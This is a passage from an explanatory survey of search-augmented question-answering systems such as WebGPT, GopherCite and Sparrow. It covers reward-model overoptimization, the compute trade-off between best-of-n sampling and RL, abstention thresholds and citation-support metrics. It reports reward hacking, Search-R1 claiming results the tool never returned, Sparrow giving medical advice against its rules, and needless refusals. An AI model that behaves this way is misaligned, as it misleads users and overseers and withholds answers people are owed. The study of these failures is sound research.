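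Quality falls only if the reward model becomes inaccurate on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the model may learn that length is always good, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anybody wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course on reinforcement learning from human feedback describes the same recurring pattern, in which the training reward climbs steadily while separate evaluations peak and decline, and the resulting answers are long and confident without being more helpful.

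Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. WebGPT's final reward models were trained on about 16,000. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

In these experiments, the widely used KL penalty did not change the gold score that a run reached at a given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. WebGPT's penalty was mild, taking an average of 0.24 points off the reward at 12 nats, and the developers also relied on early stopping.

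One result from Gao and colleagues seems to contradict WebGPT's. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, RL lagged behind best-of-n sampling at first but reached a higher peak. The two findings are compatible if WebGPT's RL run fell short of what the method could achieve, or if browsing gives best-of-n an advantage it lacks on ordinary instructions, where the model has no pages to choose. Gao and colleagues also used well over 64 samples in their best-of-n experiments. They mention seeing visually similar curves in WebGPT's own setting but give no figures.

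Developers can push RL further by collecting new comparisons. When a model starts giving answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, raters can compare some of those answers and the developer can train a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k such rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. GopherCite's developers repeated this cycle of collecting ratings and retraining four times for short answers and twice more for ELI5. That may have helped their RL model hold up better than WebGPT's, although they didn't test this.

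The gold model's score is correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out human raters' mistakes, such as accepting one-sided references. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for models that can.

### What 64 attempts cost

Each doubling of n doubles the computation but adds at most 0.69 nats, so returns diminish quickly, as Menick and colleagues saw in their ratings. OpenAI reports that even best-of-4 noticeably increased human preference for WebGPT's answers.

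A developer with a fixed amount of computation per question can draw more samples or use a larger model. Nakano and colleagues used the validation reward model to find good combinations of model size and number of samples, and chose three for their main evaluation. The cost column is a rough estimate that multiplies parameters by samples. It leaves out the computation used for scoring and differences in how long each model browses.

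| Parameters | Samples | Cost relative to the smallest system |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 1 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 68 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 3,700 |

All three lie on the frontier of the trade-off, meaning that no other combination the researchers tried scored better with less computation. By a rough count, sixteen samples from the 13-billion-parameter model take slightly more computation than one from the 175-billion-parameter model, so a single answer from the large model can't have scored higher. But drawing more samples from a small model soon stops yielding better answers, and further computation then does more good in a larger model.

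The compute needed for best-of-n sampling also depends on the size of the reward model. WebGPT's reward models were as large as the models that generated the answers. GopherCite's reward model had 7 billion parameters and its generator had 280 billion, so scoring a candidate took little compute compared with generating it.

RL takes a lot of computation during training but adds almost none when the model answers questions. Each round of WebGPT's PPO training collected 256 steps from each of 256 parallel sessions, where a step is one command or a piece of a long output. The 175-billion-parameter model went through 18 rounds, or about 1.2 million steps. A best-of-64 system would use that many steps on fewer than 200 questions if every attempt took all 100 actions. Real sessions are shorter, and updating the weights adds a good deal of computation to RL, but a service with many thousands of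 users would still use less computation overall with RL. Nakano and colleagues likewise found RL worthwhile when computation at answering time is limited. For a research team that needs a few hundred good answers for an evaluation, best-of-n is simpler and takes less computation.

### Search agents trained on checkable answers

Khan and Bhuyan tested the search agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search for post-rationalization. These agents learned through RL, with a reward for correct final answers. A program can check such answers against a reference, so training does not need a reward model that predicts what raters like.

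Rewarding only correct answers removes the main reason for stopping RL early. A long run against WebGPT's reward model could find answers that scored well but read badly, whereas an agent that names the wrong city earns no reward, however persuasive its answer is. Training can also use the reward to adjust every earlier decision in the search. If a second query leads to the right page, training makes that query more probable, even though nobody has labelled it as good.

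Best-of-n sampling can't check answers against a reference once the system is in use, because users' questions come without reference answers. It would have to choose by a vote among the answers or by scores from a separately trained model, and selection can again favor answers that the model wrongly scores highly. The two methods are alternatives when a learned reward model supplies the scores, since both can use it, but only RL can carry the benefit of checking against reference answers over to new questions. A developer can still add another form of selection after RL.

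The reward covers only the final answer, though, so an agent that ignores the pages it retrieved and answers from memory gets the same reward as one that found the answer by reading. This fits Khan and Bhuyan's finding that such training did not noticeably improve the agents' citations. They did not compare RL with best-of-n sampling, so their study can't show which would produce better answers from the same model.

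Checking against a reference also requires a question with a short, settled answer. An ELI5 question such as why some words count as "bad" could be answered well by many paragraphs, and no reference could separate them from the poor ones. Training on such questions still requires human preferences or a model of them, and developers have to watch for overoptimization, as WebGPT's developers did.

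## Deciding when to search and when to decline

DeepMind used reward models to choose among finished answers. Sparrow also used them to decide whether a reply should use a search, and GopherCite also used them to decide whether its best answer was good enough to give.

### Whether a message needs a search

"What is the radius of Earth?" calls for evidence, but "How are you?" does not. Glaese and colleagues tried four ways of making the choice:

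- Always search: the model has to write a query before every reply.
- Never search: the model replies from memory.
- Compare likelihoods: the program calculates how probable the model finds "Search Query" and "Agent" as the next name in the transcript, and continues with the more probable one.
- Try both: the model writes half of its replies after a search and half without one, and reward models pick the winner.

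Comparing likelihoods to decide whether to search takes almost no computation, but the program must decide before the search returns any results. If it instead generates answers both with and without searching, a useless page does little harm, because the program can still select the answer generated without evidence.

Sparrow tried both, with eight replies, and gave each reply the score

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − m)) · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)^(1/n)

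Here r is the reply's preference score, m is the average score on validation data, and each q is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. A reply with an average score gets 0.5 for the first factor, and one that scores a point higher gets 0.73. Replies with clear evidence tend to score well on factual questions, while an unnecessary quotation lowers the score.

The rules should also lower the score of a search that leads to a harmful reply, but the second factor is a geometric mean, which gives each rule little weight. Suppose the mean covers all 23 rules, and a reply with a persuasive web page has a preference score one point above average, a 5% chance of following the rule against medical advice, and a 99% chance of following each of the others. Its total is 0.64. A refusal with an average preference score and a 99% chance of following each rule gets 0.50, so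 it ranks lower. These numbers are invented, but the low weight on each rule may be another reason Sparrow kept giving medical advice.

To test Sparrow's decisions about when to search, the researchers asked raters whether the AI should search, before showing them any reply. Most of the test conversations were requests for information, so the researchers added 100 conversational questions. Sparrow agreed with the raters in about 90% of 631 turns. In 7% of turns, the raters wanted evidence and Sparrow showed none. Sparrow therefore showed evidence that raters thought unnecessary in roughly 3% of turns at most.

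The 7% is a share of all turns, including small talk. Sparrow left out evidence in about one in six of the turns where raters wanted it. But in 51% of these missed cases, the raters decided after reading the reply that it didn't need evidence. Some of them may have found a fluent reply convincing. In the remaining cases, Sparrow had correctly declined a question, such as a medical one, the search results were poor, or the rater had made a mistake.

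Glaese and colleagues considered this a strong result because they had trained Sparrow only on preferences between replies, never on direct labels for when to search. With the prompted Chinchilla model, trying both and choosing among eight replies produced evidence in 88% of the turns that needed it, while comparing likelihoods did so in 70%.

### Whether an answer is good enough to give

Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite to answer every question and put the decision to decline outside the model. If the chosen answer's reward score is below a threshold, the user sees "I don't know" instead. An operator can change the threshold without retraining.

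Coverage is the percentage of questions the system attempts, and quality is the percentage of attempted answers that raters find both supported and plausible. Raising the score threshold for answering lowers coverage, but it raises quality only if low-scoring answers tend to be worse. When GopherCite attempted every question, its best quality was 80% on Natural Questions and 67% on ELI5. When it attempted about 70% of questions, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

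These figures also determine how good the declined answers must have been. For 100 questions of each kind:

| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers if the system attempts all 100 | 80 | 67 |
| Good answers among the 70 it attempts | 63 | 56 |
| Good answers among the 30 it declines | 17 | 11 |
| Bad answers among the 30 it declines | 13 | 19 |

On Natural Questions, 57% of the withheld answers were good. Perfect scoring would have withheld only the 20 bad ones. Giving up 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good, which is likely for a question about drug doses but not for a pub quiz. On ELI5 the threshold is only 0.6. These estimates are rough, because 70% coverage leaves about 80 questions in one set and 85 in the other, with margins of error of five to seven percentage points.

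The 90% exceeds the 83.5% that raters gave to the human reference answers for Natural Questions. But those answers covered every question, and people who could skip the hard ones would presumably have scored higher too.

The researchers also tried thresholds on the probability the model assigned to its own answer, but thresholds on the reward score worked better. A correct explanation can be worded in many ways, so any one wording has a low probability, whereas the reward model was trained directly on judgements of support and plausibility. It is still a little surprising that one threshold suits all questions, since comparisons train a reward model only to tell which of two answers to the same question is better. The researchers also trained GopherCite's reward model on ratings of individual answers, which probably made its scores more comparable between questions.

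### WebGPT's own decision to stop

WebGPT let the model decide when to decline, so an operator had no threshold to adjust. The model could end a session with the Nonsense or Controversial command, or write an answer that avoided the question. Menick and colleagues note that WebGPT's demonstrations included such evasive answers, which allowed the model to partly hold back instead of declining outright.

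Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT almost always tried to answer the difficult questions in TruthfulQA, while GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged caution, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of them. WebGPT was still truthful more often overall. But it usually accepted the assumptions built into a question, and a model that accepts a false assumption is unlikely to label the question nonsense.

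### What a learned threshold misses

A reward threshold can only filter out answers that the reward model predicts raters will reject. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked the answer as supported and plausible. A reward model that learns from such ratings will score similar answers highly, so a stricter threshold would remove true answers with weaker quotations before it removed these.

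The raters' comments suggest that they knew the claim was not literally true. The task was at least partly at fault, because the training data had not covered cases like this. The coverage curve can't show the problem, because the quality scores on its vertical axis come from the same kind of rating.

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) measured a similar failure on a version of Natural Questions with biased evidence. Declining questions by an ordinary relevance score hardly raised accuracy on the rest. When the system instead used a critic trained to judge the risk in the evidence, declining the lowest-scoring fifth of questions raised accuracy on the rest from 52.6% to 62.0%. By the same arithmetic as above, only about 3 of every 20 declined answers were correct. A threshold can therefore work against misleading evidence if someone has foreseen the problem and trained the score for it.

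### Unanswerable questions in 2026

Newer models run many searches and usually decide for themselves when to stop. Several studies from 2026 found that searching tends to make them worse at noticing when a question has no answer.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about the future, had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points.

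The researchers suggest that the web mostly records what people know. Only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved documents indicated this, and less than 20% of the time when none did. Adding artificial documents of this kind to the collection raised abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The researchers suspect this was partly because the search tool ranked them low. Telling the models that they could abstain raised abstention to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions dropped by 1.5 points.

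Questions that require several steps are harder. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid an unanswerable step in each of 889 such questions and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. A refusal counted as correct only if it identified the right problem. With search, the best model refused correctly 42.9% of the time, and nine of the ten models did worse than without it. Depending on the model, adding search lost 20.4–67.3% of correct refusals and corrected 4.2–16.9% of failures. These percentages exaggerate the imbalance because, without search, failures outnumbered correct refusals. GPT-5.4 lost about 92 correct refusals and gained about 63, so its rate fell from 28.5% to 25.2%. All the models had their thinking modes turned off and were not instructed to abstain, so other settings might give better results.

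Models may fail to decline partly because a search tool returns its best matches even when none is relevant. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed from a Wikipedia index the pages that answered 557 questions, then had the tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Average abstention by two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, while abstention by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Search-R1, whose training rewarded correct answers but never "unknown", abstained in under 1% of cases and often claimed to have found information that the tool had not returned.

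Continuing was more justified for the two Claude 5.5 models, because they answered 37% of these questions correctly from memory. An instruction to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence raised their abstention rate to 17.3%. On Natural Questions, Opus 5.5 abstained 21 percentage points more often, but its correct answers fell by 19 points and its wrong or hedged answers by only 2. The instruction is therefore an improvement only for users who care more about being able to check answers than about getting correct ones.

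The experiment also used perfect knowledge of which questions lacked an answer, which a real tool would have to predict. A relevance-scoring network, limited to about 5% false refusals, identified only 26% of the unanswerable cases on Natural Questions and 39% on HotpotQA. An AI judge identified 61% and 71% respectively, but it also refused 28% and 36% of the questions that had an answer in the index. GopherCite has the same trade-off, but it assesses the answer rather than the search results.

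Models also differ greatly in how often they abstain when the evidence lacks the answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four openly available models passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. Gemma abstained 57.8% of the time and Nemotron less than 1%. These rates do not represent ordinary use, because each model was tested on questions it had already answered wrongly from memory, and most of the prompts repeated its wrong answer. The wording of a conversation can also cause needless refusals. When a user insisted on the wrong answer although the passages contained the right one, gpt-oss's accuracy fell 12.6 points, and it abstained more often than it repeated the user's claim.

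An external threshold like GopherCite's remains a reasonable alternative to letting the model decide. In *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), raising the threshold of a retrieval system built on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.05 to 0.30 reduced coverage from 84.0% to 74.3% and the error rate among attempted answers from 27.1% to 21.0%. About three-quarters of the additional answers it withheld were therefore wrong, a higher proportion than with GopherCite.

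*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared this approach with TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to abstain. When both answered the same share of questions, TruthRL made fewer errors than its starting model with a confidence threshold. When the threshold used the stronger confidence scores, most of TruthRL's advantage came from giving better answers, and little came from choosing which ones to withhold.

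## Measuring whether the sources support the answer

GopherCite's scores of 80% and 67% count answers that raters marked as both supported and plausible. LaMDA and Sparrow have similar-looking percentages, but comparing the three systems' numbers directly will often be misleading, because the teams showed raters different things, asked different questions and divided by different totals.

### LaMDA's groundedness

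Thoppilan and colleagues gave LaMDA 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations on many topics, and had it write the next reply. Three crowdworkers read each reply. They marked whether it made any factual claims and, if so, whether they could verify those claims by checking a known source. The majority decided. The researchers calculated three percentages:

- Groundedness is the share of replies with supported claims among all replies that make claims about the outside world.
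- Informativeness has the same numerator but divides by all replies.
- Citation accuracy is the share of replies that give a web address among replies that make explicit claims, leaving out well-known facts.

A reply such as "That's a great idea" lowers informativeness but doesn't affect groundedness. A model that rarely made claims could therefore have high groundedness, but its informativeness would be low.

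Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made any claim. Subtracting informativeness from that share gives the share of replies whose claims the crowdworkers could not verify. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way.

| Model | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with a claim | Replies with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 2 billion parameters | 45.0% | 29.2% | 65% | 36% |
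| Pretrained, 8 billion | 47.1% | 29.5% | 63% | 33% |
| Pretrained, 137 billion | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% | 30% |
| Tuned for quality and safety only, 137 billion | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% | 24% |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 53.0% | 41.8% | 79% | 37% |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 64.6% | 50.2% | 78% | 28% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% | 23% |

Groundedness rose by about 15 points from the largest pretrained model to the full LaMDA, but 10 of those points came from tuning for quality and safety, before the model had learned to use the toolset. Learning to search then mainly led the model to make more claims that people could verify, which raised informativeness by almost 12 points but hardly changed the share of replies with unsupported claims. The smallest LaMDA made about as many unsupported claims as its pretrained version, and its groundedness improved only because it made more supported ones.

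Thoppilan and colleagues also had crowdworkers write replies to the same conversations. The researchers report that LaMDA was more informative than crowdworkers who had no search tools, but much less informative than those who did. They warn that this may be a weak baseline, because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies. A careful person with a search engine would probably have done better than the crowdworkers did.

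LaMDA's groundedness and citation accuracy metrics do not measure how often the cited page supports the reply. For groundedness, a crowdworker can verify the claim in any known source. Citation accuracy, which reached 65%, is defined only by whether the reply includes a URL. In one sample conversation, a user has 184,624 apples and gives away 18,371. LaMDA replies that 6 are left and links to a homework-help site. The correct answer is 166,253, but a reply like this would still count as cited.

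### GopherCite's two questions

GopherCite's raters had to judge the quotation they were shown. They saw the title of the source page but not its address. The instructions told raters that the answers came from an untrustworthy model but that the quotations were genuine. They also told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct and to use no outside tools.

Raters judged an answer plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported only if the evidence convinced them of the whole answer. Three raters judged each Natural Questions answer, and up to six judged each ELI5 answer. The majority vote decided each rating, and a tie counted as a failure.

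Menick and colleagues ran baselines to test whether raters ignored the quotation and simply approved answers that sounded right. They took the reference answers to 115 Natural Questions items and showed each one with different evidence from Wikipedia.

| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Supported and plausible | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% | 4 |
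| The first sentence of the article | 19.1% | 22 |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% | 59 |
| The paragraph that the dataset's annotators had chosen | 83.5% | 96 |

The answers are the same in every row, so the 80-point range must come from the evidence. The margins of error are three to eight points, so the order is clear. The random sentences sometimes passed because some articles are very short. The first sentences did better because encyclopedia articles tend to open with the facts that people ask about most.

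Evidence that shared words with the question and answer was enough only about half the time. Even when each answer from FiD-DPR, an existing question-answering system, was shown with the highest-ranked passage that contained it word for word, only 58.3% of the pairs passed, although some of the failures must have been wrong answers.

The 83.5% in the last row is a practical ceiling for the measure. Annotators had picked those paragraphs because they contained the answer, yet raters still rejected 19 of the 115 pairs. GopherCite's best result on these questions was 80.0%, or 92 passes, four fewer than the reference. ELI5 has no trusted answers with evidence attached, so the same check was not possible there, and it is unknown how far GopherCite's 67% is from what a good human answer would score.

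### What Sparrow's 78% is a percentage of

Sparrow's raters answered similar questions, but during a conversation. They first said whether a turn needed a search, then marked whether each reply was plausible and whether the evidence shown supported it. If no evidence was shown, they marked whether facts from the internet could have supported the reply.

The 78% covers only the 220 turns where raters wanted evidence and Sparrow showed some. Sparrow showed evidence in 84% of the turns that needed it, so about 66% of those turns received a supported and plausible reply with evidence (0.78 × 0.84). The next table shows the same calculation for other configurations that Glaese and colleagues tested.

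| Configuration | Supported and plausible when evidence shown | Evidence shown when needed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, always searches | 61% | 100% | 61% |
| Prompted model, best of 8 | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 8 | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| Sparrow (RL), best of 8 | 78% | 84% | 66% |

The supervised model scores higher than Sparrow on the product, but the gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The product is also a little unfair to Sparrow, because it penalises the model for correctly declining to answer a medical question. But the 78% on its own overstates Sparrow's performance, since a system can raise that figure by showing evidence only when the evidence is good. The paper also understates the margin of error on the 78%. It reports a 90% interval of 2.8 points either way, but that is one standard error for 220 turns, and a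 90% interval would be about 4.6 points either way.

Glaese and colleagues also tested Sparrow with GopherCite's procedure, interface and 121 ELI5 questions. Sparrow had to search every time and choose among four replies. It scored 54% and GopherCite scored 59%, each with a margin of error of over seven points. Two versions of Sparrow therefore scored 78% and 54% on nominally the same measure. Answers to the ELI5 questions were probably harder to support than answers in the conversations, which mixed ELI5 questions with factual questions that raters had made up. The version that scored 54% also had fewer candidate replies and could not leave out poor evidence.

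GopherCite's 59% is also lower than the 66.9% it scored in its original evaluation, which used the same number of samples and the same test set. The difference is about ten questions and could be chance, but it shows how much a score can change when researchers repeat a measurement. An eight-point gap between two systems in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Attributable to Identified Sources

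A rater who has to decide whether evidence is "enough to convince you" needs some idea of what counts as part of the answer and how much inference is allowed. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, tried to define this exactly. Their framework is called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. It requires four things of a sentence:

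1. The system provides a source along with the sentence, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context.
3. Its full meaning is a declarative statement that a reader can understand without the conversation, once they know the date.
4. An ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to the source," followed by that statement, is correct.

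Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". Nobody could check that sentence alone, so the rater first works out that it means George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Linguists call this fuller meaning the explicature of the sentence. The source gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. A reader can work out his age from these dates, so the reply is attributable even though the source never states his age.

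The date matters because the truth of some statements changes with time. Harrison died in November 2001, so "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was attributable to his biography in December 2021 but would not have been in 2010.

How much inference to allow is harder to settle. Rashkin and colleagues give an example in which a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the system states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the listener has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. People with different background knowledge may judge this differently. The example would be just as debatable under GopherCite's instructions, which rule out an answer if the rater needs any extra information.

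The researchers turned the definition into a two-stage task. In the first stage, the annotator sees the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and judges whether all of the information is interpretable. If it is, the annotator then sees the source and judges whether it fully supports all of the information. Hiding the source at first proved crucial because people tend to be forgiving of ambiguity and would otherwise use the source to work out what an unclear "he" or "it" meant.

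Five annotators judge each output, and the majority decides. An output fails if it contains even one unsupported detail, uses misleading wording, or omits important context from the source. Annotators can also flag items that are impossible to judge, such as those with garbled source text, and these are excluded from the calculation.

Like Sparrow's headline number, the AIS score leaves out some outputs, because it is a percentage of only those that annotators found interpretable. On 200 conversational questions, a small pretrained version of Google's T5 model, prompted with the passage containing the answer, scored 82.6%. But annotators found only 43.0% of its outputs interpretable, so about 36% passed both stages. Rashkin and colleagues report both percentages, and anyone quoting the AIS score should also quote the percentage of interpretable outputs.

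The researchers tested the AIS framework on conversation, news summaries and descriptions of tables, and reported moderate to high agreement between annotators. Shortly afterwards, Thoppilan and colleagues described AIS as a more precise way to evaluate claims about the world, although their own crowdworkers did not use it.

### Automatic scores based on entailment

Five annotators per answer are expensive, especially when a developer may want to test dozens of versions of a model. Most automatic measures of support use textual entailment. One text entails another if a person who read the first would conclude that the second is very probably true. A network trained for natural language inference takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To score a citation, the network takes the evidence as the premise and the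 answer as the hypothesis.

For example, GopherCite's quotation about Castleford entails that the town has a rugby league team but not that it lies on the River Aire, so a good entailment network should reject that answer, as the raters did.

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) adds a question-answering step. The program picks out names and noun phrases from a reply, and one network generates a question that each would answer. A second network answers the question using only the source, and an entailment network compares the two answers. If LaMDA's draft gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the question might be "How old is Rafael Nadal?" The database entry gives 35, so the draft fails on this point. The method has the advantage of showing which detail is wrong.

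Thoppilan and colleagues say that Q² performs comparably to human annotation, but later tests of automatic measures were less encouraging. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2022) presented the BEGIN benchmark, for which Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues had people label about 12,000 replies from dialogue systems as fully attributable, not fully attributable or generic. They found that the automatic measures of the time relied on superficial cues, had trouble telling a faithful paraphrase from an unsupported statement, and did worse when the source was longer. This matters for search-augmented models, which often paraphrase long web pages.

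*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compared such measures on 11 existing datasets, after converting all the human labels to yes or no. It scored each measure by how often a supported text received a higher score than an unsupported one, so guessing would give 50%. Large entailment networks and methods that generate questions did best. The two kinds made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. *TRUE* made a large entailment network, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, the standard automatic judge for several years.

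*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) used a network of this kind to approximate AIS. In its task, a system answers a question briefly and points to a passage that supports the answer. The paper compared systems that retrieve passages and then answer, systems that answer from memory and then look for a passage, and language models that produce both the answer and the pointer without a retriever. The automatic measure, AutoAIS, correlated with human AIS ratings well enough that the paper recommends it for development. A correlation across systems is a weaker result than agreement on individual answers, because averaging over a test set can cancel out errors in opposite directions.

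A high attribution score is easy to get by copying. If a system replaces its answer with a sentence from the source, the source entails it perfectly. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) had to deal with this problem, because it takes text that a language model has already written, searches for evidence, and edits whatever the evidence contradicts. Its developers therefore measured preservation as well as attribution:

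preservation = intent · max(0, 1 − edit distance / length of original)

Here intent is 1 if the revised text still does what the original was meant to do and 0 otherwise, and the edit distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced. The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation. Suppose a system changes 20 characters in 200 and keeps the intent, so its preservation is 0.9. If its attribution is 0.6, the combined score is 0.72. A system that rewrites nearly everything might have an attribution of 1.0 and a preservation of 0.1, for a combined score of only 0.18. RARR improved attribution while keeping much more of the original text than earlier editing methods.

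### Two GopherCite answers scored by hand

When asked about the poem "9-3", GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977". Raters marked the answer as plausible because a date is a reasonable reply to the question, but it is unsupported because the lines GopherCite quoted contain no date. Under AIS, the answer passes the first stage, since the question makes its meaning clear, but fails the second. An entailment network should also reject it, and Q² would search the quotation for a date and find none.

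A crowdworker judging groundedness would in principle treat this answer differently, because they may look beyond the quotation. If the date had been right, the answer would have counted as grounded even with useless evidence. But the date is wrong. The poem is about Llanelli's rugby victory over New Zealand on 31 October 1972, and 17 March 1977 was a Thursday.

In the other example, a user asks why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, and GopherCite answers, "Because strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside." It quotes a page that contains the same statement almost word for word. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, since it explains nothing.

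The result on the other measures depends on how the answer is read. If it claims only that no other fruit has its seeds on the outside, the source states this, and the answer passes AIS, entailment and probably groundedness. Read together with the question, though, the answer claims that strawberries have seeds on the outside *because* no other fruit does. The page doesn't say that, so a strict annotator should fail the answer under AIS. An entailment score would depend on whether the developer gave the network the answer alone or with the question. The answer fails GopherCite's separate question about plausibility either way.

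### Where the measures differ

| Measure | Unit judged | Common knowledge | Quality of the source | Evidence left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA's groundedness | Whole reply | Exempt only in citation accuracy | Source should be authoritative; the crowdworker decides | A crowdworker may come across it while checking |
| Supported and plausible | Whole answer with its quotation | No exemption | Wikipedia assumed correct; title shown, address hidden | Raters cannot see it |
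| AIS | Whole output in the study; single sentences also possible | Statement must follow from the source, but readers may use background knowledge to interpret it | Outside the definition | Counts against the output if it is in the same source |
| Entailment scores | Answer or sentence | No exemption | Ignored | Ignored |

Long answers score very differently depending on whether annotators judge the whole answer or each sentence. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a one-sentence answer is fully supported 95% of the time and a five-sentence answer only 77%. Judging whole answers therefore favours systems that write little. Annotators can avoid this bias by judging each sentence separately, but they may then miss a conclusion that doesn't follow from the well-supported sentences before it.

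None of the measures deals well with bad sources. WebGPT's raters judged the trustworthiness of references, but only in the full version of their task. Rashkin and colleagues left source quality to other measures because a statement can be attributable even if its source is wrong, so a supported answer can be false. Menick and colleagues considered a list of trusted sites but rejected it as a complete solution, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject people ask about.

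Omitted evidence, which WebGPT's raters could not detect either, is even harder to assess. An AIS annotator who has the whole article can notice that the system dropped an important qualification, but not that a different article contradicts the answer. A similar problem arises when there is no consensus on a subject and the system presents one view as fact, because a page stating that view will support the answer. Catching either problem requires a search for evidence against the answer, which none of these procedures includes.

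### Language models as judges of citations

For long answers with many citations, researchers adapted the entailment approach to single sentences. The ALCE benchmark, from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), uses TRUE's network to calculate two scores. A sentence counts towards citation recall if its cited passages together entail it. Citation precision penalises a citation if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the sentence is still supported without it. This discourages systems from citing every retrieved passage after every sentence. Agreement with human labels was about 0.7 for recall and 0.5 for precision, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

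By 2025, many evaluators were instead giving a general-purpose language model the sentence and the cited text and using it as the judge. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that write long research reports. It extracts each statement with its cited web address and has a language model decide whether the page supports the statement. It then reports the share of citations where the page supports the statement and the average number of such citations per report. This adds a check that LaMDA's citation accuracy lacked, since that metric counted addresses without checking the pages.

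Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o agrees with people on whether citations support an answer in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025). The track was a public competition for systems that answer from retrieved documents. GPT-4o and human assessors rated the citations of 45 entries on 36 topics as full, partial or no support. When people worked from scratch, their label matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. When they started from GPT-4o's label and corrected it, the match rose to 72%, but some of them may have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves.

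A 56% match is poor for judging a single citation, but not all of the mismatch was the model's error. When another person judged a sample of the disagreements without knowing who had given which label, that person agreed with GPT-4o more than with the original assessor. Some of the mismatch was therefore human error, or reasonable disagreement about what counts as partial support. Using a model to compare systems over thousands of citations is thus defensible. There is less reason to trust its verdict on any one citation, especially if the claim is true and well known, because a model trained on that fact may label a passage as supporting the claim even when the passage doesn't contain it.

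## Testing whether the answers are true and preferred

A supported answer can still be false, or worse than one a person would have written. OpenAI and DeepMind had raters choose between their systems' answers and human ones. Both tested for truth with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

### WebGPT's answers against people's

Nakano and colleagues took questions from the ELI5 test set and compared the answers of their largest system, which picks the best of 64 attempts, with two kinds of human answer. They counted a tie as half a win.

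The first comparison was between WebGPT's answers and those of the contractors who had demonstrated how to use the text browser. Both sets of answers included references, and raters followed the same procedure as in the training comparisons. They preferred WebGPT's answer 56% of the time. On factual accuracy alone, the two did about equally well.

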